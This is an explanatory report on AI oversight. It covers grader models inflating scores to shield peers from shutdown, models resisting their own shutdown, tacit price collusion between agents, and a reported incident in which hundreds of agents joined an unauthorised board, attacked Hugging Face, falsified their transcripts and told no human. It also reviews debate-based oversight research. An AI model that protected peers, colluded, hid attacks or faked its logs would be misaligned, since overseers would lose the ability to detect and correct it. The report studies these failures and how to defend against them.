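Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Dietrich points out that a model that puts its own ethical judgement above an explicit instruction is harder to control, but that the operator can still respond to its refusal. The operator can read the objection and then withdraw the order, repeat it or give the grading to someone else. A raised score gives the operator no such chance, because it looks like a completed task.

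### Disputes that never arise

Suppose a worker delivers 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them faulty, and reports that all 1,000 are sound. An honest grader that rejects 80 of the faulty pieces creates 80 disputes for a human to decide. If the grader deliberately passes half of those 80, only 40 disputes reach the human. As with correlated error, the drop in disputes can look like an improvement.

But the usual test for correlated error, which checks graders on cases with known answers, may miss a biased grader. If low scores have no consequences in that test, a grader that protects its peers will mark honestly and pass. The test cases should therefore come with the same files the grader would see in real grading, including any that describe the consequences of a low score.

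Dietrich examines the risk in TRUST, a system under development that scores political statements. Three models assess each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable position, and a supervisor model combines their scores. A second round begins only if the three scores differ by more than a set amount. If one model moved its score closer to a peer's to protect that peer, the difference could stay below the limit and the second round would not begin. Dietrich has not measured whether this happens in TRUST.

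Song wrote on X that if a monitor won't flag failures because it is protecting its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks" (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026). That is true if nobody checks the cases the monitor passes, but a human who re-marks a random sample of them can still discover the bias.

### Agreement, tacit collusion and one-sided favour

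Collusion involves at least two components acting together, either by explicit agreement or tacitly, when each adapts to what it sees the others do. The peer in these experiments never asked the grader for help and did nothing in return, so the grader's protection of it was not collusion, though it may look similar.

Anthropic observed both in a pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price of 10, and were told to maximise their own profit. In this type of game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If three sellers all charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, each makes a profit of about 167. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and makes 499. The others then have to undercut it, and competition pushes the price down towards 10, so all three would earn more if they all kept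 charging 15.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because sellers of identical goods also arrive at one price when they compete fully. That competitive price would be close to 10, but Anthropic does not report what price the agents settled on. An operator could test for tacit collusion by raising one seller's price and watching whether the others follow.

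The table applies the distinction to grading.

| Kind | Example | Contact between the models | Evidence a human could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion by agreement | Two agents promise to pass each other's work | Messages | The messages |
| Tacit collusion | Two agents grade each other and return leniency for leniency | Each sees the other's grades | Grades that follow the other agent's earlier grades |
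| One-sided favour | A critic raises the score of a peer it has only read about | None | A grade that the work does not support |

Closing a private channel prevents only the first kind, and hiding the agents' grades from each other would hinder the second. Neither measure affects one-sided favour, because the critic needs only a file that mentions the peer and its fate. Searching the message logs would not find one-sided favour either, although it can expose open coordination, like that between OpenAI's agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

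### What one sentence does to a judge

The OpenBrain scenarios contain many details a model could react to, including a shared history with the peer. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reduced the situation to a single sentence. Three open-weight models judged 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One prompt did not mention consequences. The other three each added one sentence about them: models with low scores would be retrained, models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or models with high scores would be deployed to millions of people.

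The answers were clearly safe, clearly harmful or subtly harmful. The judges softened their verdicts most on the subtly harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of these subtly harmful answers that each judge called unsafe on HarmBench, one of the three question sets.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
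| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

Each cell has 150 answers, so the drop from 38.7% to 33.3% means the judge let through eight more harmful answers. Gupta and colleagues report an average drop of 2.6 points under the threat of shutdown across all types of answer on two of the question sets. However, their detailed results for the same sets show an average drop of only about 1.3 points, and the judges became stricter on some groups of answers. The effect is probably real for subtle cases, but it is small and uneven.

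A wish to protect the judged model doesn't easily explain the last column. A warning that high scorers will reach millions of people should make a judge more careful, yet it produced the largest drop in the table, from 33.1% to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. Alternatively, any added text about the evaluation may shift the verdicts. The experiment can't rule this out, because the neutral prompt had no extra sentence of similar length.

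Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. If that is right, a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias, unlike the scratchpads at OpenBrain. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so a count of zero makes it worth checking whether the search worked.

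### Judging oneself with a peer in view

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, also presented at ICML in 2026, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 in three situations where a model's evaluation could lead to a shutdown. The model evaluated itself with no peer in the context, evaluated itself with a peer present, or evaluated the peer.

The mere presence of a peer made some models protect themselves far more often. GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers had found the same tendency in Gemini 3 Pro, which resisted its own shutdown in 31% of runs when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone. In their scratchpads, some models treated their own survival as something their partner needed.

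These increases concern self-evaluation and do not measure how far a model favours a peer. Yang reports peer-preservation as a separate behaviour that varied between models. Some worked around the shutdown, some refused on principle and some complied fully. An operator may also get very different results from testing a grader alone and testing it in a team.

### Is it more than role-play?

Critics quoted by Axios suspect that the results reflect how the experiment was designed, and that the models may have recognised a simulation. An invented company with files about friendship and shutdown resembles fiction, and a model could be continuing the story. The researchers responded by repeating one scenario, which did not involve grading, in two harnesses that companies use for real agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently acted to save the peer, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a laboratory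 harness. However, the scenario was still invented.

A more specific worry is that the wording of the prompts led to the behavior. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models' schemes to save themselves almost disappeared when the prompt no longer stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers the worry about goals, but the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that other small additions to a prompt can matter too.

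Others object to the name "peer-preservation". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute argued that the models "are just doing weird things" and that the study treats them too much like people. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised, because the models learn from human data and people tend to protect one another. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the name describes an outcome, not a motive. The study lists role-play, imitation of training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine motive as possible causes, and Song says her team doesn't know which is right.

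Knowing why a grader raised a score helps predict when it will do so again. A model that is playing a part should behave better in a dry business setting, while one with an overly broad idea of harm may raise the score of anyone who would suffer from a low one. For a single raised score, the cause makes no difference, because the dispute doesn't reach the human either way.

An independent replication with five of the models supports the second explanation over loyalty among AIs. It confirmed that critics favour peers, especially cooperative ones, although the sample was too small to confirm the size of the effect. When the replicators replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models they tested protected the person about as much as the peer. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 points, and the original team also got different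 figures when it reran that model with the same set-up. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT 5.2. Because the rates vary this much, an operator can't rely on a published one and has to test the grader it uses.

### Hiding the stakes from the grader

Dietrich proposes removing model names from everything TRUST's supervisor reads, then restoring them in the records after it has decided, so that an auditor can still trace each score to a model. Nobody has tested this yet. It could help if graders favour their own kind, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether five newer models show consideration for other models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration for models from their own family. The researchers caution that behaviour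 which looks considerate may have another cause.

The main trigger at OpenBrain was the critic's knowledge that a low score meant shutdown, which hiding names would not have removed. A grader seldom needs to know this, so the operator can give it only the work and the marking scheme, and have a separate program or a person apply the threshold and its consequences. If the grader could still guess the stakes, a human can re-mark a sample of the passes, starting with scores just above the threshold, where a few extra marks are enough to change the outcome.

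## The Hugging Face attack, where no objection reached a human in time

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents knew about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and none of them told a human. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and each agent was supposed to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that nobody had authorised, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

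Three teams have investigated what happened. Hugging Face published a technical account in July, and OpenAI released its own report on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the joint findings of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

### Who learned what, and when

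People at OpenAI had several chances to notice that agents were communicating. The table combines dates from the two August reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Used a board during a security test | An alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
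| 4–6 July | Overloaded a shared service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, shut it down and made fixes |
| 7–8 July | Started a new board | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 10–11 July | Shared Hugging Face users' credentials, then attacked the company | OpenAI did not notice |
| 13 July | Lost their access | Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was affected |
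| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert started an investigation, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Responders knew about a board two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The warning had not reached the people who could have judged the whole pattern. OpenAI's report points to a failure to escalate the warning, whereas Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

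The final discovery was partly luck. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By then the attack had been over for a week.

### Whether any agent objected

On the day the two reports appeared, Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation that there was no evidence any agent had tried to report or stop the others. The METR and Redwood investigation supports the claim about reporting, but it did find some objections.

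Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after inferring that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. A different agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them can have been objectors. Most had probably stopped running before the attack took off, and over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board at that point soon joined.

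The most effective objection concerned an email. One agent had found email credentials on a hacked machine and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It had doubts, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Both agents were using the hacked machine and probably took part in the attack. The veto ruled out one of their methods but did not address the hacking itself.

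Wijk and colleagues also searched all their transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none acted on the idea. One noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another asked itself "We can notify?" and answered "No user." These were automated tests, so no person was waiting for a reply, and the agents did not look for another way to reach one. By contrast, the coding agents that asked for a human after their truce left their messages where their users might find them.

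Some agents treated the board as the authority to turn to. One saw a private key in some logs and called on the board to contain the leak urgently, although the group it was reporting to had probably caused the leak.

The search could have missed an attempt to report. It covered about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the board, so an agent that learned of the attack in another way might not be among them. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the search, and in an earlier search it had overlooked the agents' tampering with their own transcripts. A report that reached a person would be harder to miss, and OpenAI attributes its discovery of the attack to a monitoring tool.

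### Why the agents went along

One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like conformity. To see how common such reasons were, Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer, the program that would grade their work. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most agents therefore had a reason of their own to join. The labels don't show how often agents had doubts but joined because others had.

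Anderson suggests that the agents on the board were easily influenced because they were already looking for ways to cheat when they found it. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The board had attracted the agents that were stuck, which were the least likely to object to a shortcut.

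An experiment could separate the two influences by offering stuck agents the same shortcut, with and without signs that others had taken it. An internal OpenAI research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. The outside investigators could not try the experiment on the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

Training may also have contributed. OpenAI trains models to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a larger task that an orchestrator agent divides up and assigns. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason the agents deferred to one another. One agent on the board sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group, and one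 of them reasoned, "We should obey collective."

OpenAI's report adds that models had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, even when they lacked the official teamwork tool, and that training reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. The agents' deference to one another was dangerous because nobody had given any of them authority, though deference need not lead to harm and may be why the agent with the email accepted the veto.

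Another explanation is that OpenAI had disabled safeguards to measure the most its models could do. In a test after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. But some monitoring was active, and it raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The missing safeguards help explain why nothing blocked the attack, but not why the agents kept quiet about it.

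### Three investigations of one attack

Hugging Face could see what the attackers did on its servers. OpenAI could see the most, including its own systems, the training runs since May and the events after 13 July. The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI and had the contents of the board and the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The team's remit covered only 26 June to 13 July and left out training, safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

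The outside team nearly relied on an incomplete set of transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could not find most of the agents that had written about the attack, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a broader set of about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. With this set, the investigators could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, and they learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Anyone who must rely on selected records can run the same check if they also have an unselected source, such as the board in this case.

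OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside team's report. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to these terms and called for access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some editing decisions.

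Both August reports find that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the agents tried to deceive the automated grader far more than they tried to deceive any human. The reports appear to conflict about the logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had faked a command or its output, always in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. These statements could both be true if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The outside team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

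The reports also differ on motive. Fortune (2026), covering Hugging Face's account in July, wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI also says they were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers. They did not submit these answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had included no such check, so the answers would have passed.

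This is good evidence that copying answers was not enough for the agents, but the disagreement is partly about emphasis. In the sample of 100, about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. But 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions or transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. Hugging Face's server records could hardly be used to settle the matter, because an agent that copies old test runs leaves the same trace whether it wants to understand the scorer or find answers.

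No team could have read all this material unaided. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs, so it must have relied heavily on automated reading. Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported that an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the case, and it said the earlier agent might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had the board's approval.

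GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the attackers, so its analysis may share their errors. It might also protect them, as the graders at OpenBrain protected their peers. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but doubt they would have noticed a lie. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. The same advice applies to reading logs after an incident.

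### A channel that somebody reads

Agents sometimes do object, but this achieves little if no one reads their objections. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 agents worked on proofs of mathematical conjectures. Some of them complained that others were submitting fraudulent proofs, but nobody read these complaints while the experiment ran. The agents could not remove the fraudulent proofs themselves either, so the fraud continued.

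An operator therefore needs a person who reads the reports and has the authority to stop the work. The agents' instructions should also name the reporting channel and make reporting part of the task, since the agents in July saw neither a duty to report nor a way to do it. The operator can test the channel by planting a violation and measuring how long it takes a human to hear of it.

Agents may also consult one another before deciding whether to object. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which researchers tried to mislead agents that had email and chat accounts, includes a case where agents compared notes on a suspicious request. Comparing notes can reveal a pattern that no single agent would notice, such as one person asking several agents for pieces of information that seem harmless separately. But if the agents have all seen the same message and run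 on the same model, their agreement adds little. The operator also needs to see the exchange, because agents can compare notes for days without any human benefiting, as those on OpenAI's board did.

### Why a silent team may not learn to report

An agent can have a reason to stay silent even with a working channel. If a team earns a shared reward for every finished task, an agent that stops an unsafe task reduces everyone's reward, including its own. The agents in July stayed silent even though they had separate tasks and no team reward. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that a team reward would add a direct incentive for silence.

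They study this incentive in a simple game. Several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that kept silent about an unsafe task. All the agents learn from the same total, which is the value of the completed tasks minus the fines.

Suppose an unsafe task is worth 1 and has four witnesses, and the expected fines add up to 1.5 if all four stay silent. Silence then earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while universal reporting earns 0, so the team does better by reporting. Now suppose that the witnesses are copies with one shared policy. Each copy stays silent with probability p and decides independently of the others. The task goes ahead only if all four are silent, so the expected reward is

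J(p) = p⁴ − 1.5p.

A team that has learned to stay silent starts close to p = 1. If training moves it slightly towards reporting, to p = 0.9, the chance that the task goes ahead drops to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The team loses 0.34 in task reward but avoids only 0.15 in fines, so its total falls from −0.5 to about −0.69. Training then pushes the copies back towards silence, even though they would all be better off if they reported. More reporting raises the total only once p is below about 0.72.

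In general, if the tasks are worth B in total, each task has k witnesses, and the expected fines for universal silence are D, reporting is the better policy when D exceeds B. But copies that start out almost always silent learn to report only if D exceeds kB. In the example, the fines would have to exceed 4, not just 1.

Separate policies can avoid this extra cost. The auditor can check one witness often enough that its expected fine is 1.1, and spread the remaining 0.4 over the other three. If the first witness reports 10% of the time, the team loses 0.1 but saves 0.11 in fines, so that witness gradually learns to report. Once it does, the task no longer goes ahead, so the others gain nothing by staying silent and learn to report too, even though their fines are small.

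Casheekar and Tangirala tested the idea on small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. In one comparison with the same audits, putting the witnesses of each task in different networks reduced the share of unsafe tasks that went ahead by about 34 percentage points, compared with shuffling the agents into groups of the same sizes. In a later test with twice the audit budget, the difference was only about 5 points. With the witnesses separated, using the researchers' rule to choose whom to audit cut unsafe completions by about 42 points compared with another rule that used the same audit budget.

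These gains seldom solved the problem fully. The researchers wanted fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones to go ahead, since a team that reports everything is useless. With the witnesses in separate networks, only 9 of 48 runs met both targets. When all agents shared a single network, none of 48 runs met both targets if the agents decided independently, but all 48 did if one random draw decided for everyone.

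Arslan varied only the agents' instructions and found no clear sign that collective responsibility suppressed warnings. In this game, by contrast, the silence comes from training, and extra witnesses can make it harder to unlearn. But the players are not language models, and they do not exchange messages as the agents on the board did. The game also assumes an auditor can verify whether an agent stayed silent about unsafe work. After the July attack, establishing that took weeks and still depended on a model's reading of the transcripts.

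In the main game, the auditor fines audited agents for staying silent even if another witness has already stopped the task. Casheekar and Tangirala show, in an example with two witnesses, that the obstacle to learning disappears if the auditor fines silent agents only when the unsafe task goes ahead.

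## Debate and mediation before a judge who knows less

An operator that can't count on agents to object, as OpenAI couldn't in July, can assign one of them to object. Debate does this by having two models defend opposite answers to a question. An adjudicator, whom researchers call the judge, decides between them. The judge knows less than the debaters or is less capable, so debate is useful only if hearing them argue helps the judge find the truth.

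### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In this version the agents choose their own answers and may give the same one.

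In one example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each agent picks the point it expects the other can't answer.

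The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep its story consistent with everything its opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. If the assumption holds, agents trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues support it with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited computation can check an answer that comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can also settle much harder questions, such as who wins a long board game under best play. But the result assumes a judge that never makes mistakes, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

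"AI Safety via Debate" first tested the idea without people, using pixels in place of arguments. The judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then revealed three pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. This is another reason to have each component file its claim before it sees any others.

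### Narrowing a disagreement to one line

Suppose a delivery record has 64 lines, one per delivery, and the judge has time to read only one. Debater A says 12 deliveries were late, and debater B says 11. Each must give a count for each half of the record, and its two counts must add up to its total. Since the totals differ, the debaters' counts must differ for at least one half. The debaters choose such a half and split it again.

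| Lines in dispute | A's count of late deliveries | B's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 12 | 11 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 6 |
| 33–48 | 4 | 3 |
| 41–48 | 2 | 1 |
| 45–48 | 1 | 0 |
| 45–46 | 1 | 0 |
| 46 | 1 | 0 |

The judge opens line 46, reads "due 14:00, arrived 14:20" and rules in A's favor. Six halvings were enough to narrow 64 lines down to one, and 20 would be enough for a million lines. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a count of prime numbers that the judge could never repeat in full.

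The judge now knows that B misread line 46. A's total is right only if the debaters also counted the other 63 lines correctly, and nobody has opened those. If both overlooked the same late delivery, the judge would never learn of it from the debate.

The method also needs a line that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. One line also can't settle a dispute over interpretation, such as whether 14:20 counts as late if the contract allows a half-hour delay. And a conclusion may rest on many weak pieces of evidence rather than one decisive line.

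People can make mistakes even on simple checks, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the chance of such mistakes in its guarantees. The judge in the example checks the sums at six splits and then reads a line. If each of these seven steps has an independent 2% chance of error, the judge makes at least one mistake in about 13% of debates (1 − 0.98⁷).

### What the experiments of 2024 found

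*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier tests with people in which debates of one or two turns about a story the judge hadn't read did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results with longer debates on the same kind of question. The debaters, running on GPT-4 Turbo, could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds. A program marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those quotations.

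The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, the wrong one half the time, while the judge asks it questions. Human judges were right in 60% of cases without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. For model judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The human judges had passed a selection process, and the questions had clear answers in the text, so 88% is what debate can achieve under favourable conditions.

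Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tried nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models as the only judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. It clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters and was merely less capable, the advantage was small or absent. Even with a hidden text, debate did worse than giving the judge the text. An operator should therefore keep debate for records too long or too technical for the judge to read.

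Kenton and colleagues also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend, and the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. When one of two debaters chose the answer and the other had to oppose it, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often than with a single adviser, and wrong answers far less often. Letting the AI choose its answer is closer to practice, where an agent usually defends what it believes and the operator doesn't know whether the belief is true.

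### Newer debaters and human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a debater before human judges with their own opinions. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate with three short statements per side, and chose again.

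Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, with a single adviser. The gain with debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had merely confused the judges into guessing, their accuracy would also have risen. The percentages suggest that the group had about 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% clearly from guessing. But accuracy in another group, whose members read debates before discussing them, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though it suggests that the debate group's improvement was more than a return to chance.

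Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they already thought, and suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. When they combined several people's answers, weighted by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the sample.

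Results with model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. It also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The two larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. To imitate a mistaken judge, the researchers also put a false belief into some models' instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that keeps such a belief may just be following its instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily debate corrects a sincere mistake. They do show that an operator needs to test a cheaper model before replacing a human judge with it.

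*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system, but success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger relative to the overseer.

### When persuasion and truth part

A debater wins when the judge chooses its answer, whether or not the answer is true. This matters more as models become more persuasive, and they are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. In one, AI systems and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, each tried to change people's minds about British policy in written conversations. The debaters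 had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

These conversations had no opposing speaker, and policy questions seldom have one correct answer. The experiment therefore measures how far an AI system can move a person, and is closer to the single adviser than to a debate. In a debate between two models, both sides have the same persuasive power. When Khan and colleagues selected each debater's most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the selection. Judges became less accurate when the researchers did the same for a single adviser.

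Having an opponent may still not protect a judge from misleading rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches with a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a trick.

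Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. An opponent able to reply might have reduced the effect, though only if the judge recognised that its objection was sound.

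Judges in the study were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. An operator can avoid the problem by having both sides write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did.

The most promising safeguard is evidence that the judge can verify. Khan's judges, who could rely on checked quotations, reached 88% accuracy, while Carro's, who had no source text to check against, reached 58%. The tasks and judges differ too much for a strict comparison. In Liu's study, however, judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Better judges may simply be more likely to look for such evidence, but it takes little effort to have debaters cite log entries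 and let the judge open them. A genuine quotation can mislead by leaving out the next line, so the judge should also be able to open the surrounding entries.

Limits on length also help. The AI systems in Hackenburg's first experiment averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A word limit doesn't make a debater honest, but it limits how many claims the judge has to check.

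*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. It interprets this as some support for the original assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, though a model can sincerely believe something false.

None of these experiments used models trained to win the debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as part of training. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a model judge decides. Training this way reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intends. Carro and colleagues cite another recent study in which training with a weak model judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

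### Mediation between models

If a weak judge has trouble deciding between skilled opponents, the opponents could try to settle the dispute themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. The study instructs two models, called consultants, to look for the truth together without a separate mediator.

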